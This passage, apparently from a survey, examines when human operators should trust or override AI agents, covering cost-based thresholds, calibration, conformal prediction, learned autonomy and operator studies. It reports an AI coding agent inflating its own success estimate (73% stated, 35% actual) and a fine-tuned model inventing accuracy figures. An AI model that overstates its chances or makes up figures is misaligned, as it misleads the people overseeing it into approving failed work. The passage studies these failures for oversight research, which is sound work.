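GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate of the chance that its finished software repairs would work was 73%, but only 35% of them worked. Under these assumptions, an operator who believed the estimate would let the agent run and expect to lose 0.35. The actual average loss would be 2.25, compared with 1.0 for taking over. The extra loss of 1.25 is V + L multiplied by the distance between the true chance and the threshold (5 × 0.25). An estimate of 55% would also have been far too high, but it would have caused no extra loss because it is below the threshold, so the operator would still have taken over.

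Every value in the table is negative, so an operator who can drop the task without penalty should do so. The agent's attempt is worth making only if p exceeds L/(V + L), which is 80% here. The operator's attempt would need a 90% chance of success because k is also subtracted from its value. The 60% threshold therefore applies only when someone has to do the task.

Raising L doesn't push the threshold above h. If L rises from 4 to 49, the threshold only moves from 60% to 69%, because the larger loss applies to the operator's failures too. The threshold can exceed h if the operator's failures do less damage than the agent's. If the loss is 4 when the agent fails but 1 when the operator does, taking over is worth −0.1 and the threshold rises to 78%.

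Two recent papers use special cases of this rule. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assumes that the human is always right, so h is 1 and the threshold is one minus the ratio of the labour cost to the error cost. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), a small language model hands work to a larger one. Once the small model has finished, the threshold is the larger model's success rate minus the ratio of the handover cost to the error cost.

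### Inspecting the plan first

At p = 0.6 the operator gains nothing by choosing well between trusting and taking over, since both are worth −1.0. An inspection can do better. Suppose it costs 0.1, catches 80% of bad plans and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, and the operator takes over whenever it flags a plan. Out of 100 plans, 60 are good and 40 are bad:

- 54 good plans pass and succeed, gaining 54.
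- 8 bad plans pass and fail, losing 32.
- The inspection flags 38 plans, 6 good and 32 bad. Taking these over loses 38.
- The 100 inspections cost 10.

The total is −26, or −0.26 per plan.

With these numbers, inspection is worth 2.4p − 1.7 and is the best choice when p is between about 29% and 88%, a range that includes both the stated 73% and the true 35%. An operator misled by the 73% would still inspect, and would lose an average of 0.86 per plan instead of the 2.25 lost by approving without inspection. Inspection gives some protection against an inflated report, but only if the inspector can tell good plans from bad ones. A check that caught only 30% of bad plans and flagged 20% of good ones would be worth −0.98 at p = 0.6, almost no improvement over deciding without inspection. A second language model reading the finished work may be about this unreliable, since such reviewers ranked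 software repairs poorly.

### When agent and operator fail on the same tasks

So far, we have assumed that the operator has a 70% chance of success whether or not the agent would have failed. That is unlikely if the same tasks are hard for both.

Let r be the share of the agent's failures that the operator would turn into successes, and s the share of its successes that the operator would turn into failures. Taking over raises the chance of success by (1 − p)r − ps and is worth doing when this exceeds k/(V + L). If the operator's success is independent of the agent's, r is h, s is 1 − h, and the expression reduces to h − p, as before.

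Now suppose a group of plans has a true success rate of 35%, and the operator would rescue only 15% of the failures and spoil 5% of the successes. Taking over raises the success rate by 0.65 × 0.15 − 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.08. That is less than the 0.1 needed to justify taking over, so the operator should leave these plans alone or find someone more capable. If the operator succeeds on 70% of all tasks but only 43% of these, using 70% in the rule would lead them to take over when they shouldn't.

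In Shaikh's test on 257 short programming tasks, the smaller model solved 62.3% and the larger one 80.9%, but the larger one solved only 54 (55.7%) of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed. Both models failed the other 43, so even handing over exactly the right tasks would have raised the success rate only to 83.3%. A human might share fewer of an agent's weaknesses than a larger model from the same family does. Operators can check this by recording their success rate on the tasks they take over, instead of relying on their overall rate.

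### Why good calibration isn't enough

Suppose an operator overrides every plan in which the agent's confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of plans that still run, and selective risk is the average loss on those plans, which is the failure rate if every failure counts the same. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a system's overall performance with a risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk at each level of coverage. If the confidence score is useful, risk falls as the operator raises the threshold and fewer plans run.

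The forecasters below are hypothetical. Each rates the same 100 plans, of which 60 would succeed, and the operator's costs are the ones given earlier.

| Forecaster | Reports | Failures in the most confident half | Failures in all plans | Average value with a 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% for every plan | 40% | 40% | −1.00 |
| Informative and calibrated | 90% for half, 30% for half | 10% | 40% | −0.25 |
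| Informative but inflated | 99% for half, 75% for half | 10% | 40% | −1.00 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but its risk-coverage curve is flat, so no threshold helps. The inflated forecaster has the same curve as the informative, calibrated one because it ranks the plans in the same order. But its reports all exceed 60%, so the operator lets everything run. Discrimination determines how good the available trade-offs are, and calibration lets the operator use the costs to choose the right one.

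*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) points out that performance under a cut-off depends on how well the score ranks cases by likely correctness. A good ranking is all an operator needs if they have time to take over a fixed number of plans. An operator who wants to apply the cost rule also needs accurate probabilities near the threshold, or enough past outcomes to find the cut-off by trial and error.

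Confidence scores that rank attempts well overall can still rank the most confident ones poorly. In the live household tasks in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, higher confidence did not reliably mean more success within the trained agent's most confident 10% of early steps. An operator who raised the cut-off within that range would let fewer attempts run but would not reliably reduce the failure rate.

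Shaikh shows that expected calibration error (ECE) can still reveal a problem. ECE never exceeds the average gap between the agent's estimate and the best estimate possible from the same evidence, and that gap limits the loss from bad decisions. A large ECE therefore proves that the gap is large, but the gap can also be large when ECE is small. For this reason, Shaikh recommends training the estimate to minimise the Brier score instead.

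### Agents that apply their own threshold

Often the agent decides whether to act or ask, and its developer may never have specified a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds implied by the behaviour of eight models. The models predicted, for example, whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. For each case, the model was told how accurate a simple prediction rule had been on similar cases. It made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a human. The implied threshold is the stated accuracy at which the model would pass half of its decisions to a human.

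| Model | Implied threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would pass on most decisions even with a perfectly accurate rule. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompt gave no costs. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a much less cautious agent without asking for one.

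The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as asking, which makes 75% the correct threshold for acting. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62.0% of cases without this information, 63.9% with it, and 78.8% when it could also reason at length first. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 75.8% with the information alone and 87.1% with more reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected-loss calculation raised its score to essentially 100%, including on a kind of task left out of the training. But the fine-tuned model still needed to be given the probability. When the researchers removed the accuracy statement from the prompt, it made up accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%.

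Even a model that looks well calibrated on average can have difficulty estimating its chances accurately. GPT-5-mini's behaviour implied that it expected to be right 80% of the time, close to its actual 78%, but on individual sets of cases its estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. If an agent overstated its chances by 38 points on every plan, the operator could compensate by moving the cut-off from 60% to 98%, but no single adjustment would have corrected GPT-5-mini's estimates.

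### Asking for help at a guaranteed success rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets a cut-off from labelled examples, and it works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in a system called KnowNo, for robots whose plans come from a language model. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo handles such a request as follows:

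1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives a probability to each letter.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off fixed in advance.
4. If one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

To set the cut-off, people label the right option in a set of example scenarios. Suppose there are 99 examples and the target success rate is 85%. The basic method lists the probabilities that the model gave to the right options, from highest to lowest, and takes the 85th as the cut-off. If that value is 20%, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 20%. When the plastic bowl is at 55% and the metal bowl is at 35%, the robot keeps both and asks for help. If they were at 85% and 10%, it would go ahead with the plastic bowl because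 only that option meets the cut-off.

This works because a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the ranking. The right option is therefore kept at least 85% of the time, however poor the model's probabilities are. KnowNo uses 400 examples and a slightly stricter cut-off, so the guarantee holds for 99% of the example sets the researchers might have drawn.

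Plans with several steps need a further adjustment because each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent. The researchers calibrate on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option at any step. The robot then applies the cut-off from this calibration at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole task.

The guarantee has several conditions:

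- New scenarios must come from the same distribution as the examples.
- The person must answer correctly whenever the robot asks.
- The text given to the model must describe the objects accurately.
- The robot must be able to carry out the action it chooses.

The last two conditions matter in practice. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the target was 85%. KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

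The promised success rate also describes the robot and its helper together. If the target is 85% and the robot asks for help in 70% of scenarios, all of the permitted failures could occur in the 30% it handles alone, and it would then fail in half of those. An operator who needs a limit on unsupervised failures has to separately measure the selective risk, which is the failure rate in the scenarios the robot handles alone.

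Asking can also take up a lot of the operator's time. In 50 trials of sorting toy food with a robot arm, KnowNo chose correct plans 76% of the time, just above its 75% target, compared with 41% when the robot never asked. To do so, it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. This workload depends partly on the quality of the model's confidence estimates. On the kitchen scenarios, GPT-3.5 reached the same 87% planning rate as the original model, PaLM-2L, but needed help 86% of the time instead of 67%.

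### Waiting, and actions that can't be undone

If the agent can safely continue, the operator doesn't have to decide immediately. Suppose p is 60% and watching one more step will change the estimate to either 90% or 30%, with equal probability. The average estimate is still 60%, but waiting is useful because the operator can respond to whichever estimate appears. They let the agent run at 90%, which is worth 0.5, and take over at 30%, which is worth −1.0. Waiting is therefore worth −0.25 on average, compared with −1.0 for deciding now.

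This assumes that the operator can take over just as well after the extra step. Suppose the step cancels a non-refundable ticket, and the operator then has only a 30% chance of putting things right. Taking over is now worth −3.0, while letting an agent with a 30% chance of success continue is worth −2.5. The operator should let it run, and the average value of waiting is (0.5 − 2.5)/2 = −1.0, so watching the extra step has gained nothing. The threshold for letting the agent continue has also fallen from 60% to 20%, but only because the operator is less able to help. The operator should therefore inspect or override just before an irreversible action, while there is still a good alternative.

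Shaikh works out how the threshold should change during a task when waiting has little downside. In his simulation, a rule that compared only "hand over now" with "finish alone" began with a threshold of 83%. The smaller model's starting chance of success was 60%, so the rule handed over 62% of the tasks at the first step. A rule that allowed for future evidence kept its threshold between 2% and 8% until the last step, when it jumped to 75%. This rule got more answers right (96.0% compared with 93.4%) and cost less. But the simulation favours waiting, because a late handover costs no more than an early one and is just as likely to succeed.

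In the test on real programming tasks, Shaikh used a fixed threshold of 50%. The smaller model handed 37% of the tasks to the larger one, on average 29% of the way through its answer. The pair solved 74.7% of the tasks and generated about as much text as the smaller model would have alone. Letting the smaller model finish before deciding gave a similar success rate but took 41% more text than the smaller model alone. These text figures overstate the saving in computation, because the larger model needs more computation for each word. Acting early also meant relying on a weaker signal, since the AUROC of the model's estimated chance of success rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end.

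### Learning from the operator when to act alone

A designer may not know p, h and the costs for every situation that a robot will meet. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, have the robot learn from its supervisor's reactions instead. Their example has four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the human does | What the robot can learn from |
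|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | No approval or override |
| Verified | Approves or rejects each action beforehand | Approvals and rejections |
| Supervised | Watches and can intervene | Overrides, or their absence |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | No feedback |

The robot estimates how likely the human is to approve, reject or override each action in each situation. It then plans with the combination of actions and levels of autonomy that has the lowest total penalty, counting both the task and the human's involvement. The robot must get the human's permission before trying a level that it isn't yet allowed to use, which Basich and colleagues call gated exploration. They recommend strict initial limits where failure would have serious consequences.

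One test case is a car that has to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Before it enters the lane, it can stop and wait for approval. Once it is there, waiting is dangerous and another car may have closed the gap behind it, so the initial limits replace approval with supervision, where the human takes control if necessary.

In a simulated campus delivery task, the robot asked for approval on 45.8% of its actions in the first run. By run 150, it performed 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to the human. It needed about 275 pieces of feedback to learn nearly the best level of autonomy for every situation it could still meet on that route. The simulated car needed fewer than 60 to do the same for almost 90% of its situations.

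The method learns what the supervisor will accept, which may differ from what the robot can do. Basich and colleagues say their measure of competence describes the human and robot together, so a supervisor who misjudges the robot will hold it at the wrong level. Their proof that the robot eventually finds the best level assumes that the supervisor's feedback is consistent and settles into a stable pattern. But even sensible feedback would look random to a robot that can't tell doors it can push from doors it has to pull. If a sensor wears out or the campus changes after learning ends, this method alone won't return an unsupervised robot to supervision, because the robot receives no feedback.

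### When the operator has an opinion too

The threshold rule uses the agent's reported confidence as the only evidence about the plan. Most operators also form their own impression, and they would naturally trust a plan more when either the reported confidence is higher or their own impression is better. A rule that works this way is called monotone. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that in some situations no monotone rule is the best one, even though the machine's confidence is perfectly calibrated and the human's confidence is informative.

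The 200 plans below are an invented example. The threshold is still 60%.

| Agent's report | Operator's impression | Plans | Successes | Success rate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Good | 75 | 60 | 80% | Let it run |
| 70% | Doubtful | 25 | 10 | 40% | Override |
| 50% | Good | 50 | 18 | 36% | Override |
| 50% | Doubtful | 50 | 32 | 64% | Let it run |

The reports are perfectly calibrated, since 70 of the 100 plans rated at 70% succeed and 50 of the 100 rated at 50%. The operator's impression is also informative, since 62% of the plans that look good succeed and 56% of the doubtful ones. But when the operator is doubtful, it is best to override the plans rated at 70% and trust those rated at 50%. Few people would discover that rule, or follow it if told. The best monotone rule lets only the first group run, and with the earlier costs it loses 0.05 more per plan than the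 best rule overall. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are or how large the losses are.

The problem arises because the reports are accurate on average across the operator's impressions, but not within each one. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the reports separately for each level of the operator's confidence, a form of multicalibration. The operator records an impression before seeing the report, and the software then shows the success rate for plans with that combination of operator and machine confidence. In the example, the four groups would get reports of 80%, 40%, 36% and 64%, and a plain 60% threshold would give the best choice for all four. The researchers call confidence values human-aligned if the success rate never falls when the machine's confidence and the human's both stay the same or rise. They prove that multicalibration is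 enough for this, and that a monotone rule can then be optimal, or nearly so if the alignment is approximate. The drawback is that each level of operator confidence needs its own record of outcomes.

Their evidence from real decisions is suggestive. The researchers analysed 15,063 judgements by 471 people on four tasks, such as identifying a city from a photograph or deciding whether a comment was sarcastic. People did better with the machine's advice than without it on all four tasks, but they outperformed the machine alone only on the city task, where its confidence was most closely aligned with theirs. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the researchers advise caution until someone varies alignment within a single task.

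*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) studied 703 people playing an online card game. Better alignment was associated with better decisions, and multicalibrating the machine's confidence improved both. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows that alignment also makes the best rule quicker to learn. Its data from two human studies show that this benefit can persist under some departures from perfect alignment.

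These studies cover single yes-or-no decisions. An operator supervising a long plan makes a series of them, and each affects what the agent does next. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect extending their theory to such sequences to be much harder, partly because multicalibration for sequences is an open problem.

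## What do operators do when they are shown an agent's confidence?

People act on a robot's confidence reports. In experiments with simulated robots, participants took control more often when the reported confidence was low, and accurate reports led to fewer failures or higher scores. But participants also followed reports chosen at random, so inaccurate reports can mislead operators.

A confidence report is useful if it helps operators let good plans run and stop bad ones, which can mean trusting the agent less. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) model what an agent's display should show its operator. They think a display that exposes an unreliable agent should lower trust, so they don't expect trust to rise as displays reveal more. They also count it as an error when an operator replaces a bad plan with another bad one.

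### Sending the truck or cancelling the trip

In *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*, McGinley and Ahmed describe an online experiment that tested whether FaMSeC reports help people supervise the doughnut truck. Each of the 255 paid participants saw 30 delivery problems and decided for each one whether to dispatch the truck or cancel the trip. Depending on their group, they received the truck's outcome-assessment report, its solver-quality report, both or neither. The reports gave ratings in words instead of the underlying scores.

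A successful delivery earned 1 point, a capture lost 1 point and a cancellation lost 0.25. Dispatching a truck that has a probability p of arriving therefore earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is better than cancelling whenever p is above 37.5%. For example, a truck with a 45% chance of arriving should go, because dispatching it loses only 0.10 points on average. A dispatcher who sent only trucks with more than a 50% chance would cancel too many trips.

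Participants couldn't compare the report directly with 37.5%, because the outcome index isn't a probability. They had to work out from experience which ratings justified a dispatch.

According to McGinley and Ahmed, receiving either report or both still had a strong positive effect on the total score and a weaker positive effect on trust. The researchers had also expected faster decisions, but the effect on decision time was negligible. Israelsen and colleagues make a narrower claim, that participants who received both reports did significantly better than the other groups. Neither paper gives average scores or effect sizes, so it is unclear how much one report helps on its own. In principle, the outcome report should have been enough for this choice, since it already simulates the policy the truck will follow. A solver-quality report is more useful to someone who can order a longer search,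 which these dispatchers couldn't do.

Israelsen and colleagues measure success by the number of completed deliveries, which can be misleading. Suppose 15 of the 30 trips have an 80% chance of success and the other 15 have a 20% chance.

| Dispatcher's choice | Average deliveries | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch every truck | 15 | 0 |
| Cancel every trip | 0 | −7.5 |
| Dispatch only the 80% trips | 12 | 5.25 |

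The best dispatcher completes fewer deliveries than one who ignores the reports and sends everything. McGinley and Ahmed's result, based on a score that also counts captures and cancellations, is therefore more informative.

Israelsen and colleagues see the small rise in trust as a good sign. The delivery task was difficult, so a large rise might have meant that simply seeing a report reassured participants. A small rise is more consistent with participants adjusting their expectations to what the truck could do.

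### Taking over the controls

Dispatchers could only cancel a trip, but many operators can do the job themselves. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, gave 155 online participants that option. They had to get a simulated robot across a grid where they could see only the area around the robot and the places it had already explored. They could steer it themselves, let it drive, switch between the two at any time, or abort the task. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure. Debris knocked the robot off course only when it was driving itself, so a person had an advantage in some places.

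Before a task, the participant might read that "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The five possible ratings ran from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants received informed reports, which the software based on 100 simulated runs of the task, while others received ratings that it chose at random. The researchers also had some robots follow their policy and others pick a random move half the time. Every participant also did a set of tasks with no report. The researchers didn't tell participants which version they had.

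The bonus payments created a threshold here too. Operators began each task with 5 points and lost all 5 for failing, 3 for aborting, and 0.1 for every manual move. If the robot had a probability p of arriving, letting it drive the whole way earned 5p points on average. This was more than the 2 points left after aborting if p was above 40%. Someone who steered for 30 moves would finish with 2 points at best, the same as for aborting. It was worthwhile to take over briefly near a hazard and then hand back control.

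Participants failed significantly less often with informed reports than with no report. Conlon and colleagues report an effect size of 0.22 on Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, but their test statistic and number of tasks imply about 0.15. Their test also treats 904 tasks as independent, even though each person did several, so the evidence is weaker than the very small p-value suggests. Whether the robot followed its policy or drove erratically had an effect of 0.35.

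Participants also aborted more tasks when they had a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been tasks they gave up on rather than completed. Aborting was often sensible. For example, if a robot had a 20% chance of arriving, letting it drive earned 1 point on average, while aborting earned 2.

Conlon and colleagues measured who was in control by subtracting the participant's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total. For example, 24 robot moves and 6 participant moves give 0.6. Participants steered more when the report was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good", with or without the random reports included. The researchers noticed that people tended to follow a report regardless of its accuracy.

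The shift in control therefore shows only that people paid attention to the reports, since they would have shifted control in the same way if every rating had been random. The experiment also does not show how much harm a bad report does, because its statistical test of outcomes excluded random reports.

Even the informed reports may have been wrong for some robots. The simulations followed the robot's policy, but the erratic robots moved at random half the time. If the simulations didn't include those random moves, the reports were too optimistic for the erratic robots, and accurate reports might have produced a larger benefit.

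If an operator followed reports as readily as these participants did, a language-model agent that overrates its finished software repairs would get many bad ones approved. However, the participants were supervising a simple robot in short tasks, and a professional reviewing code might be more sceptical.

Israelsen and colleagues also mention an experiment with a physical robot, whose successes and failures had visible consequences. They say the findings were similar but give no figures.

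### A detail that made operators less careful

A confidence rating doesn't explain why a plan might fail. Adding an explanation can help an operator catch mistakes, but more detail isn't always better. Wright, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017) with 60 people who each supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles. Over three missions, a software agent recommended 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. Participants could catch the wrong ones by following messages from a commander. They also had to watch camera feeds for hostile targets and answer questions about the situation.

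The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw the reason for it, and the third saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one hour or six hours.

| What the agent showed | Wrong recommendations accepted (out of 6) | Correct recommendations rejected (out of 12) | Trust rating (12–84) | Usability rating (8–56) |
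|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 | 46.8 |
| With a reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 | 40.8 |
| With a reason and its age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 | 45.8 |

When recommendations came without a reason, participants accepted 54% of the wrong ones, about what they would have done by tossing a coin. When recommendations came with a reason, they accepted 19%. They rejected correct recommendations about as often in both cases, so the reasons made them better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The reasons probably gave them something specific to compare with the commander's messages.

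Adding the age of the information raised wrong acceptances back to 44%. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. An operator who learns that a warning is six hours old may not know whether to discount it, and may then leave the decision to the agent.

The researchers also suggest that the extra information was beginning to overwhelm people, but this has less support. Participants' workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did eye-tracking measures, which covered only 12 people per group. The simulation also paused while participants decided, so they weren't short of time. With such small groups, though, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in workload.

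The harm from the extra detail is less clear in the overall scores. Accepting every recommendation would have given 12 correct decisions out of 18. The average was 14.1 with the recommendation only, 15.7 with a reason added, and 14.7 with the age added as well. The improvement from adding a reason narrowly missed statistical significance, and the drop after adding the age was not significant either.

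Individual results also varied widely around the averages. Twelve participants made all 18 decisions correctly, and six of them were in the group that saw the age of the information, so some people evidently knew how to use it.

People can also accept a wrong recommendation faster when it comes with a reason. Participants who made this mistake took about 6 seconds when they had a reason and 8 seconds when they had only the recommendation. Wright and colleagues suggest that this could indicate less deliberation. The finding is tentative because only 11 people in the group with a reason made the mistake, but it fits the earlier examples in which a plausible-looking software repair raised a reviewing model's confidence.

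In a second experiment, participants also received information about the alternative route. The agent's reasons then made little difference to how often people accepted bad advice, although adding the age still seemed to make them less careful. Differences between individuals mattered more than in the first experiment. An operator who can check a plan against independent information may need the agent's explanation less.

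Neither experiment tested a confidence level. Stating that the new route had a 60% chance of being right would have been easier to interpret than the age of a warning. It might also have given participants a reason to stop reading the commander's messages.

### Higher trust and better decisions

In the first convoy experiment, the group that accepted the fewest wrong recommendations also gave the agent the lowest ratings for trust and usability. Its trust rating was significantly lower than that of the group shown the age of the information, and its usability rating was significantly lower than both other groups'. Choosing a display by these ratings would have ruled out the one that best helped users reject wrong recommendations.

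One explanation is that the reasons made the agent's mistakes easier to see. The agent was wrong a third of the time, so operators who noticed this had good grounds for rating it lower. Chen and colleagues would predict this outcome for an unreliable agent.

In the grid experiment, informed reports reduced failures but didn't significantly increase trust. Ratings of the robot's capability came close to a significant increase (p = 0.06), but ratings of its reliability did not (p = 0.25). Better driving had a much larger effect, raising both ratings by at least one standard deviation. Conlon and colleagues suspect that their questionnaire partly explains why the reports didn't significantly increase trust. Its questions were about the robot's performance, so participants may have thought only of its driving and not of its ability to assess itself.

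Some studies measure trust without asking people to decide anything. In *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (Thierauf, Law and colleagues, 2024), 20 online participants watched videos in which a robot had to use a jammed gripper to pick up a container. They rated their trust in five versions of the robot on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the robot did | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Failed without comment | 2.33 |
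| Failed, then said that it couldn't pick up the caddy | 2.73 |
| Failed, then explained that its gripper was jammed | 3.82 |
| Said beforehand that it probably couldn't, then followed a new instruction | 4.01 |
| Said beforehand that it probably couldn't, then used another method | 4.53 |

Participants trusted each of the last three robots significantly more than either of the first two. The differences among the last three were not significant.

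The two robots with the highest ratings also completed the task, so it is hard to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of success. The first three robots are easier to compare because they all failed. Admitting the failure added little, while giving a specific cause raised trust by about 1.5 points over saying nothing. The results may somewhat reassure designers who worry that operators will lose confidence in an agent that admits doubt. But the participants never had to use the explanation, and a robot that gave a false but plausible cause might have earned the same rating.

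### Words or numbers

The truck and grid experiments used ratings in words and did not compare them with numbers. Words are quick to read, but their meaning depends on cut-offs that the operator may never see. The grid robot's confidence was rated "very good" when its index reached 0.75, while the simulated aircraft described earlier used that rating for anything above 0.5. An index of 0.6 would be "good" on the robot's display and "very good" on the aircraft's, so an operator who moved from the first to the second could become more willing to let a plan run just because the wording changed.

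Participants in the grid experiment read descriptions of the ratings and passed a quiz before they started. Operators who see the same words without training might interpret them less consistently. A number avoids hidden cut-offs but can be misread if it isn't a probability, since few people would guess that an index of zero can mean an even chance.

McGinley and Ahmed propose a lunar rover display that would show the operator the spread of simulated results behind the confidence rating. The operator could also change the minimum acceptable outcome and see how the reported confidence changes. They expect operators to lose less trust after a failure if the display shows why confidence was low, for example because the route had several obstacles that were hard to avoid. Given the results of the convoy experiments, such a display needs to be tested for its effects on decisions as well as trust,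 and for how those effects vary among users.

### Timing

Participants in the truck and grid experiments received the confidence report before the task began. That timing suits a decision about whether to start, but Conlon and colleagues warn that the report can quickly become outdated in longer or more complex tasks, leading people to push a robot beyond its abilities. The physical-robot experiment came from work on robots that reassess themselves when conditions change, but Israelsen and colleagues do not say how much the updates helped supervisors beyond the initial report.

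Asking a robot for its confidence again doesn't guarantee a current answer. In one demonstration, Thierauf and colleagues cut the power to a robot's motors and then asked for the probability that it could approach a screw. It answered 1.0. After failing to carry out two commands, it gave a probability of 0 for fetching another object. The robot estimated its chances from the results of its actions, so it had to fail before it could detect the fault. An operator who asked before then, even just before an important step, would have received an estimate based on outdated evidence.

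### Learning whether a report deserves attention

People judge an agent partly by what they have seen before. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), an early version of Israelsen and Ahmed's survey of trust in autonomous systems, describes an experiment with unmanned ground vehicles. Operators were more likely to use a vehicle of medium ability if they had first worked with a good one rather than a poor one. They also learned to trust a vehicle of low ability as long as it behaved consistently. Consistency lets an operator learn when to step in, even if the machine is often wrong.

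All participants in the grid experiment trained with a robot that drove well. This may have made those who were later given an erratic robot rely on it too much at first.

Participants also had few chances to discover that a report was random, because each set had only four tasks. Suppose a robot succeeds 80% of the time regardless of what it reports, and software picks one of five ratings at random. A given task then has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of combining a "very good" rating with a failure, which would be striking evidence that the rating meant nothing. Over four tasks, only about 15% of participants (1 − 0.96⁴) would see this even once.

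Unnecessary overrides are even harder to notice. When a robot reports low confidence and the operator takes over, the operator doesn't find out whether the robot would have succeeded. If a truck rated "bad" would arrive 60% of the time, a dispatcher who cancels every such trip will never learn this. Operators can find out by occasionally letting a low-confidence plan run where failure would do little harm, or by testing those plans in simulation.

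### Workload and the operator's own ability

Truck dispatchers and grid drivers had one job, while the convoy supervisors had several at once. Busy operators benefit most from a short report, but they also have the least time to check it. Chen and colleagues expect that adding information to a display will usually increase workload, since there is more to read. They suggest that in urgent situations an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasoning in between. A success probability would fit that description. But the convoy experiment shows the risk of leaving the reasoning out, since participants who saw only recommendations accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

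How people can respond to a low-confidence report also depends on their alternatives. The truck dispatcher could only cancel, and the convoy supervisor could only keep to the original route. The grid driver could steer around debris but might still hit a crater.

The grid experiment doesn't show how often taking over rescued a failing plan or how often it spoiled a working one, and the override rule requires both figures. Its failure counts combine crashes under manual control with crashes by the robot, so they may include participants who took the controls after a low rating and then drove into a crater themselves. Recording who was in control at each failure would show whether an override prompted by a report was useful.

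## How do agents in everyday use signal doubt, and how do their users respond?

Devin, Cognition's coding agent, rates its confidence in a task as green, yellow or red. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks questions, presents plans for approval and, in some settings, requests permission before it acts. Neither company describes a percentage chance of success that a user could compare with an override threshold.

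### A traffic light for software tasks

Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) introduced the colours. Devin gives a rating at the start of a session, after making a plan, and whenever it answers a question about the code. Suppose an engineer is considering giving it a ticket, which is a written request for a fix or a new feature. Based on the setup guide from Cognition and Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, the exchange goes like this:

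1. The engineer adds a "Devin" label to the ticket.
2. Devin searches the company's code, then posts a comment with a colour, the relevant files, a step-by-step plan and any questions that a person has to answer.
3. Green means that Devin can do the task alone, and the engineer can click a link to start it. Yellow means that Devin has questions. Once it has the answers, it rates the task again, often as green. Red means that a human engineer should probably do the task.
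4. After the session starts, Devin typically writes a more detailed plan, often with links to the code it relies on.
5. By default, it waits 30 seconds for feedback and then goes ahead. The engineer can remove the time limit by choosing "Wait for my approval".

The engineer can open the linked code to check whether Devin has found the right part of the program, which a colour alone wouldn't show. Thirty seconds might be enough to notice a wrong file, but not to check a long plan.

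The engineer doesn't know how often green tasks succeed. Cognition says that tasks rated green are twice as likely as those rated red to end in a merged pull request, a proposed change that the project accepts. It doesn't give the two rates or explain how it measured them. They could be 90% and 45%, or 30% and 15%. With the 60% threshold from the earlier example, the engineer should let green tasks run in the first case and take them over in the second. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of success, because reviewers miss bugs and may be more willing to accept work that Devin rated green.

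The colours indicate whether Devin can do a task but don't account for how much harm a failure would do. A spelling correction and a change to the payment system could both be green, although the payment change needs a much higher chance of success. Cognition also suggests that companies can have a green label start the work automatically, in which case nobody considers the damage a failure on that task could do.

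### When Claude asks and when users interrupt

The best field data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Its samples include 500,000 Claude Code sessions and 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the records, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

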